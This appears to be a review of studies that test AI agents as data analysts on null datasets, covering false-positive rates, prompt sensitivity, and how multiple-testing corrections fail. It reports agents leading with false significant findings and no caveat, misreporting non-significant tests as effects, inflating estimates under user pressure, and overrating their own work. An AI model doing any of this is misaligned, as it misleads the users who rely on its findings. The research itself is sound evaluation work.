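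Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common real predictors are. Suppose an investor gives Opus 1,000 datasets, 100 of which contain a predictor with an R² of 1%. Under neutral instructions, Opus would report about 74 real effects and 303 false ones, so 80% of its findings would be wrong. With the added sentence, it would report 45 real effects and about 25 false ones, so 35% would be wrong. That is a large improvement for someone who would invest based on each finding. Sol would report only about six real effects, too few to be of much use to someone who wants a list of leads to check.

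Another approach is to let the agent build the model but use a fixed test outside its control to decide whether there is an effect. Liu applied such a test to the submitted models, using the 360 months that the agents had not seen. The test gave false positives in at most 5% of the null datasets for every AI model, but it detected only 25% to 28% of the predictors for the three commercial ones, partly because 360 months is a short record for such weak signals. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which a referee that the agent cannot alter scores each proposed investment factor only on market results that arrive after the factor is submitted. When a simple script proposed the factors, three deliberately leaky referees admitted 5 to 11 times as many inadequate factors as this one did.

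### One sentence about prior research

In the earlier round, Liu had also varied the instructions without setting a standard of evidence. One version added a sentence saying that prior research indicated a real signal, and another added one saying that this kind of forecasting was very unlikely to work. The three commercial models analysed the same 160 datasets, a quarter of them null, under both versions and under neutral instructions.

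| Share of positive verdicts | Skeptical | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Opus changed its verdict in 50 of the 160 datasets, Sol in 74 and Terra in 100. In the 40 null datasets, the optimistic sentence raised the false positive rate from 15% to 32% for Opus and from 15% to 57% for Sol. Terra's figures are harder to interpret because Terra was the model that exploited the repeated returns in these datasets, and it did so less often under the skeptical instructions. When Liu recounted those runs in the way least favourable to the finding, the gap between optimistic and skeptical instructions shrank from 53 points to 42.

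Some shift in response to the instructions is defensible, because if previous studies really had found a signal, a careful analyst would need less new evidence to expect a win. Before seeing any data, Opus already put the chance of beating the benchmark at 15% on average under skeptical instructions, 28% under neutral and 33% under optimistic. But the sentences in the instructions were the same whether or not a predictor existed, so they carried no information about the dataset. When a user mentions a hunch in a request, the reported finding may partly reflect that hunch.

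A skeptical sentence is also a poor substitute for a significance level. It cut Opus's false-positive rate to 10%, but it also cut the detection rate to 32% for predictors with an R² of 1%. A regression test would apparently detect more of these predictors at the same false-positive rate, though the comparison is imprecise because there were only 40 null datasets.

### Repeated runs and stated probabilities

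Liu had each model analyse 40 of the main datasets three times under neutral instructions. Half the datasets were null and half had a predictor with an R² of 1%. Opus reached the same verdict all three times on 85% of the datasets with a predictor and 80% of the null ones. The corresponding figures were 70% and 85% for Sol, 70% and 70% for Terra, and 15% and 45% for Qwen3-32B. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time.

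Differences between runs on the same dataset accounted for about a quarter of the variation in Opus's verdicts and just under half of the variation in Terra's. The rest came from differences between datasets. A user can therefore remove some of the noise by running the agent several times and taking the majority verdict, but this won't remove errors that recur in every run.

The probabilities that came with the verdicts added little. In the earlier round, Liu used the Brier score to check how well they predicted whether a forecaster who knew the true model would beat the historical mean. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower is better. Opus's stated probabilities scored 0.309, worse than the 0.221 from giving every dataset the same average probability. After a correction for bias, they scored 0.210,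 only slightly better than the 0.212 from the yes-or-no verdict alone.

The probabilities were more useful for judging whether a predictor existed. Ignoring every verdict in which Opus put its chance of winning below 60% would have cut the false-positive rate on the main datasets from 34% to 5%, while still detecting 50% of the predictors with an R² of 1%. These rates are close to those of the corrected regression test. For Sol and Terra, a similar reduction in false positives required a cut-off of 70%. Liu found these cut-offs using the same results they were meant to improve, and a user with real data would not have such results.

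Liu also gave Opus real returns on two well-known investment strategies, buying cheap companies and buying profitable ones. Opus had seen some of this history in training. When asked, without any data, for the first strategy's returns in 120 past months, it gave answers for 28 of them, almost all exactly or nearly right. But recognizing the data did not seem to drive its predictions, because it predicted a win in all 20 runs, ten with the real names and dates and ten without. Only three months of returns came after the end of Opus's training data, too few to tell whether any of those predictions was correct.

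## Randomized trials in which the treatment does nothing

Under Liu's neutral instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 reported an effect in 34% of null datasets and GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%. Gunsilius and colleagues gave the same two models data from a randomised trial with many outcomes and asked for a finding. Every effect was again set to zero, but Opus led its report with a significant result 54% of the time and Sol 88%. The experiments scored answers differently, but Sol had the lower error rate in Liu's and the higher one in this trial, so an error rate measured on one task may be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

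### An employment programme and three placebo studies

The simulated trial has 2,000 participants at four sites. Half the participants at each site, chosen at random, enter an employment-support programme. The data include each participant's age, sex, education, household and work history at the start, and nine outcomes after 6 and 12 months: employment, weekly hours, monthly earnings, financial security, food insecurity, debt in collections, psychological distress, self-rated health and enrolment in training.

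The simulator gives each participant two hidden traits, roughly job prospects and wellbeing, which drive the outcomes. For example, a participant has a job at follow-up t if

C(t) + 0.8D − 0.4 + ε > 0,

where C(t) is the person's job prospects at that time, D is 1 for people who had a job at the start and 0 for everyone else, and ε is random noise. The treatment appears in none of the outcome equations, so its effect on every outcome is exactly zero. The outcomes still correlate with one another, as they would in a real trial. Someone without a job, for instance, has zero hours and zero earnings.

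A codebook specifies the agent's statistical method, a least-squares regression of an outcome on the treatment and the site, with robust standard errors and a two-sided t-test. The agent chooses the outcome and the follow-up, and it may add baseline characteristics as controls or run the regression within a subgroup.

Gunsilius and colleagues told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". They asked it to explore the data, compare outcomes, follow-ups and groups of participants, and choose a finding to lead with. Its report had to explain the choice and discuss the alternatives and the finding's exploratory nature. The agent also had to save a program that reran only the chosen analysis and returned its p-value.

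The placebo studies used nearly the same request with data from three published economics papers. In the first, a large employer offered health screenings and wellness classes to about two-thirds of the participating staff and surveyed them one and two years later. In the second, a third of a group of mothers, nearly all teachers, watched a video about how their choices about work affect later income and pensions. The third was an online survey of American consumers, half of whom had supposedly read a short module about markets for everyday goods. The first two treatments had been reshuffled and the third was invented, but the codebooks omitted this. All three studies had preregistered plans, but Gunsilius and colleagues withheld these because a plan would have interfered with the selection they wanted to study.

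GPT-6-Luna's reports led with a significant result for 97 of 99 simulated datasets and 99 of 102 placebo datasets (97.1%). The placebo total includes all 34 datasets from the wellness study, 33 of 34 from the mothers' study and 32 of 34 from the consumer survey. On the simulated data, 88 of 100 reports from GPT-6.1 Sol led with a significant result, as did 74 of 100 from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 52 of 97 from Claude Opus 5.5. Chance would rarely produce gaps this large between models, so the rate does not depend on the request alone. Only Luna analysed the placebo studies, so these results do not show how the other three models would behave on real data.

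### How a search makes a finding almost certain

Each choice that an agent leaves open until it has seen the data adds further chances of a false positive.

| Search | Tests | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, if the tests are independent |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome at one follow-up, all participants | 1 | 5% |
| Nine outcomes at two follow-ups | 18 | 60% |
| The same 18, for men and women separately | 36 | 84% |
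| The same 18, for each of the four sites | 72 | 98% |

Splitting the sample by site is effective because each person belongs to only one site, so chance patterns at different sites are unrelated. Correlations among the outcomes lower the percentages in the last three rows. But the agent can also split the same 2,000 people by parenthood, education, age or work history. Each of these splits adds some chances of a false positive, though fewer than new participants would.

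Control variables give the agent a second attempt at each test. If the controls explain 30% of the variation in an outcome, the estimates with and without them have a correlation of √0.7, or about 0.84. The chance that at least one of the two is significant is then about 7.5%. Both versions are valid and permitted by the codebook, so an agent that gets a p-value of 0.07 without controls can add a few and may get one below 0.05.

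But the agent still has to choose which of the results it finds to report. In its significant reports, Luna stated a median of 90 tests. With no real effects, 90 tests yield 4.5 significant results on average, however strongly the tests are correlated. Sonnet and Opus stated medians of 342 and 378 tests, enough for about 17 and 19 significant results by chance. If their other searches were about as long, the Claude models must often have had significant results available and led with something else. Search length therefore doesn't explain why Luna had the highest rate.

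Gunsilius and colleagues found more direct evidence that Luna chose analyses for their p-values. As part of a method for correcting those p-values, they reran Luna on random subsamples of each dataset. Luna chose its original analysis again in 10% of the subsamples where that analysis looked at least as significant as before, and in only 0.3% of the others.

The false-positive rates of 4.1% to 5.9% on fresh null datasets indicate that the chosen tests were sound. The programs in that check came from versions of the trial with a real effect, but the agents wrote them under the same request and codebook. If each program ran on 4,000 null datasets, the number used when the effect was present, about 200 tests with true rates of exactly 5% would show nearly the same spread from sampling error alone. A reviewer who read only the final program would have found nothing to correct. Miao, Pritchard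 and Zou (2026) reported a similar result in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*: 86% of their agents' analyses passed an AI review of the methods, although agents with different personas often drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues could not reproduce this persona effect with newer models.

### What the reports disclosed

A significant p-value is less misleading if the report also explains how the agent got it. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol read the first 800 characters of each report, with the statistics masked, and judge whether that opening gave a concrete reason to doubt the finding. Just calling the finding exploratory didn't count. Sol then read the full report and recorded how many tests the agent said it had run and whether it had corrected for them. Every column of figures in the table except the first covers only the reports that led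 with a significant result.

| Agent | Led with a significant result | Opening gives no concrete reason for doubt | Opening says the finding fails | Tests stated (median) | Agent applied a correction | Opening gives the corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 1% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 70% | 18% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 65% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
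| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

Multiplying the first two percentages in each row gives the share of all reports that led with a false finding and gave no concrete reason for doubt at the start. That share is about 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. The models differ much more on this measure, which is probably also closer to what a hurried user experiences. However, it ignores any warnings further down and relies on the judgement of one model, Sol, which also judged its own reports.

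Sol and Sonnet both corrected every significant lead finding for multiple testing, but Sonnet was more than three times as likely as Sol to say in the opening that the finding had failed the correction. After 312 tests, the simplest correction requires a p-value below about 0.00016, which a search of that length produces by chance only about 5% of the time. Most of Sol's reports therefore probably contained a number that undermined their headline. The fault in those reports was in the writing, since Sol had already done the calculation that should have changed the opening.

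People who work with an agent may not correct for a misleading opening in its report. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The practitioners chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, and 77% of them repeated its talking points when they later had to justify their choices. This suggests that experts would tend to adopt whatever emphasis an agent gave them. But both options were defensible, so the trial doesn't show that experts would accept a false finding with a caveat on the second page.

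### Why the agents' own corrections do not guarantee 5%

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If an agent listed the 18 combinations of outcome and follow-up before seeing the data and always multiplied by 18, it would report a significant corrected result in at most 5% of null datasets, no matter how it chose among the 18. This guarantee depends on the list being the same for every dataset.

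The agents instead counted the tests they happened to run. Even a complete count of those is not enough, as a two-stage search shows. An agent first runs 18 tests and, if any passes the threshold of 0.05/18, stops and reports it. Otherwise it runs 36 more and applies the threshold for all 54, which is 0.05/54. If the tests are independent, the chance of a false finding is

1 − (1 − 0.05/18)^18 × (1 − 0.05/54)^36 ≈ 8%.

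A third stage with 72 further tests and a threshold of 0.05/126 raises this to 10.6%. The agent counted every test it ran at each stage, but when it stopped after 18, it did not count the tests it would otherwise have run. Gelman and Loken's argument about unrun analyses applies here to the correction itself.

To keep the rate at 5%, the agent would have to use the strictest threshold from the start. In *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, Zrnic and Fithian (2022) describe the standard solution as correcting for every question that could have been asked. They show that it is enough to correct for the questions that could plausibly have been selected given the data, which allows a milder correction when this rules out most of them. Both approaches require knowing what the analyst might have chosen, and nobody can list all those choices for a language model given an open-ended request.

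The list of analyses that an agent counts can change greatly from run to run. In the minimum-wage data, Sol reported an effect with p = 0.027, counted 26 specifications and corrected the p-value to 0.70. Gunsilius and colleagues then shuffled the state labels so that the wage rise could have no effect, and ran the same model with the same request 200 times. It counted between 12 and 1,252 tests, with a median of 30. On subsamples of the original data, between a quarter and a third of the runs chose an analysis that was not among the first 26, and all the runs together produced 129 different analyses. Correcting for 26 specifications therefore did not guarantee a 5% error rate, although it was enough to make the original result non-significant.

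Gunsilius and colleagues also object that a multiplicity correction guarantees its error rate only on average over the analyses an agent might report, not for each one. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, illustrate the difference with a simulation in which one candidate has a real effect, the rest have none, and the analyst always picks the largest estimate. Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence intervals for the chosen candidate contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when that candidate had no effect. A candidate with no effect is chosen only when its estimate is unusually far from the truth, so the interval is least reliable when the choice is also wrong. This matters to someone who acts on a particular finding, but it does not explain why the corrections fail in a planted-null test, because the tester measures the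 average rate, which a correction over a fixed list would control.

Corrections can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated datasets in which the programme did raise employment, Sol always reported the same analysis, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and for none in the other nine. With Sol's corrections, 30 of the 49 effects remained significant, while a correction based on the p-value's distribution when Sol reports that analysis kept 39. Some effects in uncorrected runs remained significant while effects with similar p-values in corrected runs did not, so the result depended on whether Sol happened to apply a correction. Correcting for several tests does not have to cause this loss, though. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) argues that for every method that conditions on how hypotheses were selected, there is an unconditional one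 that rejects at least as many hypotheses.

### Did the agents only do what they were asked?

One could object that these agents did their job. They were asked for a compelling finding, invited to compare outcomes and groups, and told that the purpose was to motivate another study, for which a tentative lead is useful. Searching for leads is a normal part of research. The saved program also had to return the p-value of the chosen t-test without repeating the search. Gunsilius and colleagues criticize the agents for never returning a corrected p-value, but the required format left little room for one.

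Part of the 88% seems to come from the request itself, which invited Sol to explore. Another version of the experiment required a compelling finding but didn't tell Sol to search. In 51 of 100 null datasets, Sol then led with the programme's effect on employment at 12 months among all participants, an obvious choice for an employment programme. Under the original request, it can have led with that result in at most about 17 of 100, because only 12 of its leads were not significant and this test should be significant in about five null datasets.

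However, the request didn't force the agents to lead with a significant result. Nearly half of Opus's reports led with something else under the same instructions. The request also called for a *defensible* finding and a discussion of its exploratory nature. The best of 90 comparisons is defensible as an idea to test next, provided the reader knows it is the best of 90. The objection therefore excuses searching through the comparisons, and even leading with a small p-value, but not presenting that result in the opening as evidence that the programme works.

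The agent could still have honestly led its report with the same result if it had stated near the start how many comparisons it had made and how often a search of that size finds something as strong by chance. For example, after 342 comparisons with a smallest p-value of 0.003, it could have written that about one result this strong would be expected even if the programme did nothing (342 × 0.003 ≈ 1). It could then have recommended fixing that one analysis in advance and testing it on new participants, which suits a team that is already planning another study. Reporting that no programme effect stood out from chance would also have been honest, and more useful if the team was about to spend money on a follow-up.

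None of this is strictly outcome switching, because neither the user nor a registered plan had named an outcome for the agent to abandon. Whether it is p-hacking depends on what the report discloses. A report that hides the search is p-hacking, but a Sonnet report that opens by saying its finding fails correction for multiple testing is not. Many of Luna's reports fall somewhere between, because they describe the search in the body but give no reason for doubt in the opening.

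Letting the analyst choose the outcome also makes a real effect harder to detect. In the version of the trial where the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment fixed in advance was significant in 79% of datasets. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's chosen analyses on new data with the same effect, 68% of the results were significant.

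## Real datasets with every column shuffled

Gunsilius and colleagues let their agents decide which effect to report. Rewolinski and colleagues instead gave an agent a yes-or-no question that named the relationship, such as whether better-looking instructors get higher ratings from their students. The agent still chose the sample, the control variables and the model.

The questions come from *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 12 datasets and research questions drawn from published papers, many of which textbooks or later reanalyses had also used. Rewolinski and colleagues left out one dataset, about how many fish visitors catch per hour, because its question has no yes-or-no answer. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model than those Liu and Gunsilius tested. It answered each question with a score from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes") and a written explanation. Its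 instructions were to answer "no" when a relationship lacked consistent statistical significance.

### Five changes that should not matter

The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with its real values and 100 times with every column shuffled independently, for a total of 2,200 analyses. Every run included one of five changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst's answer. One change added columns irrelevant to the question, another replaced the column names with labels such as "feature1", and a third swapped the names among the columns. The last two each added a sentence before the question, one expressing a strong belief that the answer was "yes" and the other that it was "no".

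On the real data, the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores in every dataset. Splitting 100 scores into five groups at random would explain about 4% on average, so the changes had little or no systematic effect. This was true even of the leading sentences, which is surprising because one optimistic sentence shifted the verdicts of Liu's agents considerably. The instruction about significance may explain the difference, since Liu's agents had no such standard.

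### The two checks

The first check, the Yes check, uses a bootstrap to test whether the agent's mean score on the real data is above 50. It resamples the 100 scores 10,000 times, and the p-value is essentially the share of resamples whose mean is 50 or lower. A dataset passes if the p-value is below 0.05.

This p-value describes the agent's behaviour, not the relationship in the data. A low value means further runs on the same dataset would probably also average above 50. If a chance pattern in the dataset misled the agent every time, the dataset would pass easily. With enough runs, even an average of 51 would pass.

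The Overlap check compares the scores on real data with those on shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues turn each set of 100 scores into a smooth curve with a total area of 1, which is high where scores are common and low where they are rare. If f_real and f_shuffled are the two curves, the overlap coefficient is

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx, with x running from 0 to 100.

The result is the area that lies under both curves. It is 0 if the curves never overlap and 1 if they are identical.

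A dataset passes the check if its overlap is below 0.2. If both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2), where d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (Pastore and Calcagnì, 2019, *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*). An overlap of 0.2 then corresponds to means about 2.6 standard deviations apart. If real and shuffled data were equally common, someone who guessed from a single score which kind it came from would be wrong 10% of the time, which is half the overlap.

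The cut-off is a matter of judgement. Calignano, Perugini and colleagues point out in *How do my distributions differ?* (2026) that an overlap alone does not indicate statistical significance. They also warn that the smoothing can be inaccurate near the ends of a bounded scale such as this one.

### Results on eleven questions

| Question | Mean score, shuffled | Mean score, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
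|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do modern humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
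| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified web page help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
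| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's social learning vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

The agent's average answer to shuffled data was a "no" on every question. These averages allow only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. If the shuffled scores followed bell curves with the reported means and standard deviations, about 4% of all shuffled runs would score above 50. The rate would be 15% to 18% for the questions on affairs and social learning, and close to zero for most others. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so the true figure may differ somewhat, but it is probably far below GPT-6-Luna's 98% in the employment trial, where the agent chose the outcome itself.

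The questions about mortgages and class size have almost the same mean score on real data, but only the mortgage dataset passes both checks. If scores followed a bell curve, about four in ten runs on either question would score 50 or lower. Rewolinski and colleagues count the mortgage dataset among those where a user can reasonably trust the agent's "yes". The class-size dataset, which they call `caschools`, fails the Overlap check, and they take this as a sign that the "yes" may not be grounded in the data.

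That reading of the class-size result seems too harsh. Scores on the shuffled data average 17, so most of the overlap must be at low scores, where some of the runs on *real* data also ended up. The dataset fails because the agent often answered "no" on the real data, which do contain an association. *Analysis of the Test Score Data Set*, part of an online econometrics textbook, fits five regressions to these data, and all five estimates of the association are statistically significant. Without control variables, each additional student per teacher is associated with test scores 2.28 points lower. With various measures of the students' background held constant, the difference is 1.0 to 1.3 points.

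Another part of the textbook, *An Application to Test Scores and the Student-Teacher Ratio*, suggests a possible source of the agent's "no" answers. When the regression also includes spending per pupil, the estimate shrinks to 0.29 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.55). Districts with small classes tend to spend more, which makes it hard to separate the effects of class size and spending. An agent would therefore tend to answer "no" if it controlled for spending and "yes" if it didn't. Rewolinski and colleagues did not test this explanation. But the question was only whether a lower student-teacher ratio is *associated* with better performance, and in the simplest regression it clearly is.

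Failing both checks doesn't prove that an effect is absent either. *The development of human social learning across seven societies* (van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2018), the source of the last question in the table, found that children's reliance on social information and their preference for following the majority both varied across cultures. The preference for the majority also followed a U-shaped curve with age. A regression that allows only a straight-line effect of age could easily miss a U shape, and an agent might answer "no" because only part of a compound question holds. Either could explain a low score on data that contain real effects.

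### One run or many

At least one run produced a "yes" on each of the 11 real datasets, including the six that failed one or both checks, but a "yes" was not always likely. Scores on the monkey question had a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of only 5 points, so at most about five of the 100 runs can have scored above 50. A user who runs the agent once is more at risk with a question like the one on class size, where "yes" and "no" are about equally likely.

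Rewolinski and colleagues also drew smaller sets of runs from the full 100 to see how many a user would need. For eight datasets, five to ten runs were enough to match the full set's classification at least 95% of the time. The football question needed about 15. With fewer than about 50 runs, the class-size classification matched the full result less than half the time, and the mortgage classification did not become stable until nearly 100.

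Very small sets can be misleading. If all of the first three scores are above 50, every bootstrap sample also averages above 50, and the Yes check gives p = 0.0001. When 60% of runs end in a "yes", three in a row will do so 22% of the time.

Most of the disagreement between runs appeared late in the analysis. In a separate experiment on ten of the datasets, a language model compared pairs of analyses step by step. The analyses were most alike in their explanatory variables, less alike in their control variables and models, and least alike in their conclusions. The harmless changes made the conclusions vary more but did not shift them in a consistent direction.

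### How the agent said "yes" to noise

According to Rewolinski and colleagues, two mistakes account for the vast majority of "yes" answers on shuffled data. One is misreading statistical significance. In a shuffled version of the data on affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of those with children had had an affair. The agent ran two tests, which gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, both far from significant. It nevertheless scored the question 80 and wrote that "having children is associated with a lower likelihood of extramarital affairs". Searching through many analyses for a significant result would not explain this error, because the agent's tests correctly showed no significant difference and it then misreported them.

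The other mistake is to run several tests and base the answer on the one with the lowest p-value. On the shuffled chimpanzee data, the agent fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts whose variance exceeds their mean. Sex was significant (p = 0.012), while age (p = 0.31) and help from another chimpanzee (p = 0.14) were not. No effect was significant in an ordinary regression. The agent scored the question 60, citing "modest evidence that sex influences efficiency".

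Rewolinski and colleagues classify the chimpanzee case as p-hacking, but it is mild. The agent had a good reason to prefer the first model, and it disclosed the failed tests in its explanation. The wording of the question also contributed, because it covered three factors at once. If one significant factor is enough for a "yes", even a single sound model will lead to a "yes" about 14% of the time when none of the three matters (1 − 0.95³).

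### Outcomes with a known amount of signal

Rewolinski and colleagues tested how much signal the agent needed by setting the signal in their simulated outcomes to 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. The agent analysed each version 25 times. At 0%, every dataset failed both checks. In general, the scores rose and the overlap with the shuffled data fell as the signal grew. Scores for the questions on affairs and dyslexia went down, because the signal ran in the opposite direction to the effect those questions were about.

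In a large dataset, a tiny effect can be highly significant. With 10,000 rows, a variable that explains 1% of the variation has a t-statistic of about 10. But a significant effect of smaller classes, for example, may still be too small to justify a school's spending on more teachers. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore repeated the checks with the 1% datasets in place of the shuffled ones. The football and mortgage questions no longer passed, because the agent's average answer to a 1% signal was a "yes".

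### Asking the agent how stable its answer is

Asking the agent how far to trust its answer would take much less compute than running 200 analyses per question. A second copy of GPT-5.2-Codex read each finished analysis, including the code, but could not run anything. It estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a higher score. Rewolinski and colleagues compared this estimate with the share of the other runs that actually scored higher.

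Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. By this measure, the agreement was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70.

These correlations are weak, but the task was hard. A reviewer who sees one analysis and knows nothing about the others has little basis for guessing whether its score is high or low for the group, so an estimate near 50 is sensible. The task is even harder when the scores are close together, as they were for most of the shuffled datasets. The result shows that the reviewer's estimate can't replace repeated runs, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent knows when a conclusion is wrong.

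Programming provides more direct evidence on that question. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a model review its own finished solutions to 100 coding tasks. It gave them a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% worked. When asked to look for bugs first, the model lowered its estimates by about 11 points for solutions that worked and 12 for those that failed. Its estimates were therefore less inflated, but it was no better at telling working solutions from failed ones.

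### What a full shuffle leaves out

Nearly all these results come from one agent, which may have seen some of these well-known datasets in training. Renaming the columns would not hide a study's identity, because its research question is still in the prompt. But memory can't explain the main pattern, because an agent that only repeated remembered answers would have given the same scores after shuffling. Instead, the score for instructors' looks fell from 70 to 7. Memory could still have influenced the scores on real data, where a remembered finding and the evidence may agree.

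A full shuffle breaks the relations among the background variables as well as their relations to the outcome. The simulation with 0% signal partly tests whether this matters, because it replaced only the outcome and left the other columns intact. The agent's answers on the simulated data overlapped with its answers on fully shuffled data by more than 0.2 on every question, which rules out a drastic difference between the two kinds of null but not a moderate one.

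Neither kind of null contains confounding, where a third factor, like the scanner in the brain-scan data, creates a misleading association. In the class-size data, for example, holding the share of students still learning English constant cuts the estimated effect of class size from 2.28 points to 1.10. An agent that ignored such factors would find strong associations in the real data and none after a shuffle. It could pass both checks while confidently answering "yes" to a question about cause and effect, even if the true effect were zero.

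## Pressure to find significance in null results

When Rewolinski and colleagues added a sentence expressing a strong belief in one answer, their agent's scores barely changed. A researcher with a disappointing result may push much harder, and has a reason to do so. Briggs and colleagues found that over 90% of political science papers highlight significant results. Two experiments from 2026 varied what the user wanted. In one, agents analysed data while the user pressed them for a significant effect. In the other, a model received finished statistics and only wrote them up.

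### Four published null results and eight prompts

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's, running on GPT-5.2-Codex. The agents analysed data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. Eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find significant results. The study ran 640 sessions, enough for each agent to analyse each dataset ten times under each prompt.

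A published null is only an estimate near zero, so these datasets are less suitable than planted nulls for counting false positives. They still work well for comparing prompts because the data stay the same. If an agent's estimates are consistently larger when the user asks for a significant result, the request caused the increase, whatever the true effect is.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two failings in analysts, being unable to find the truth and letting something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. The comparison also helps to separate these, because an agent that gives a sound estimate under a neutral prompt and an inflated one under pressure can evidently do the analysis.

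*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two AI agents that gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts. When openly asked for significant results, the agents refused on the grounds that this was scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when a prompt presented a search through specifications as a form of uncertainty reporting, they searched systematically and their estimates grew.

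The agents evidently reacted more to the stated purpose of the search than to the search itself. Refusing every request for such a search would not be a good solution, because honest researchers often rerun an analysis with different samples and control variables to see how much the answer depends on those choices. If they report all the estimates, readers can see this too.

Searching through many specifications becomes misleading when the analyst reports the most favourable estimate as the main result, or uses it to claim how large the effect could be. Suppose 200 specifications give estimates between −1.5 and 2 percentage points, most of them near zero. The 2 is the largest of 200 estimates, not the upper end of a confidence interval, and another 200 specifications of the same kind would have an even chance of producing a larger one.

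Unlike the agents that refused, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result for almost every null dataset in the employment trial when asked for a "compelling, defensible finding". This may be because Luna could choose among many outcomes and groups, whereas Asher's agents were estimating effects that published papers had already defined. The request to Luna also never mentioned significance, so it contained less for a model to recognise as misconduct.

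Some models refuse even the milder request. In the minimum-wage data, Gunsilius and colleagues found that Claude refused to open with its strongest-looking finding, on the grounds that choosing the lowest of about 30 p-values "would overstate the evidence". Claude had still run all those analyses and refused only to lead with the best result.

Ten sessions per combination of agent, dataset and prompt are also too few to show that an agent never gives in. If all ten ended in a refusal, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of giving in would still reach 28%. Pooling the datasets and agents narrows this interval but can hide a weakness that appears in only one dataset or agent.

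Memory may have helped keep the estimates stable. The models could have read the four papers in training, and an agent that remembers a null result has a reason to distrust a large estimate. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about the role of memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a slightly newer OpenAI model, tried to reproduce results from 54 social science papers using the original materials. Claude averaged 93.4% accuracy and Codex 62.1%. Claude was ahead both on papers published before the models' training data ended and on later ones, so its lead can't come only from papers it had seen.

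However, reproducing a result is a different task from resisting a user who wants another one. A more direct test would add an effect of known size to the data behind a published null result. An agent that still reported the null, despite a clear effect in the file, would probably be relying on memory.

### Why flexible designs allow more inflation

Under the reframed prompt, the estimates grew more in studies whose design allowed more defensible ways to analyse the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which discusses the same problem in experiments on AI systems, argues that the risk of a specification search depends on the cost of each extra run and the number of defensible choices. Agents have made extra runs cheap. Grossmann (2026), in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, describes how Andy Hall, one of Asher's co-authors, used AI to design and carry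 out an extension of his own research paper in an hour. The main limit on a search therefore becomes the number of defensible choices the design allows.

The number of specifications is only part of this. It also matters how much their estimates differ. Suppose the true effect is zero and k specifications give estimates with the same standard error, SE, and a correlation of ρ between any two. With normally distributed noise, estimate i is

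SE × (√ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ),

where Z₀ is noise that all the specifications share and Zᵢ is noise specific to one of them. Choosing the largest estimate exploits only the specific noise. On average, that estimate is SE × √(1 − ρ) × m(k), where m(k) is the average maximum of k independent standard normal variables. It is about 1.54 for ten specifications and 2.51 for 100.

| Specifications | Correlation between estimates | Largest estimate, on average | Chance that it is significant in the desired direction |
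|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.34 SE | 5% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.56 SE | 8% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.09 SE | 14% |
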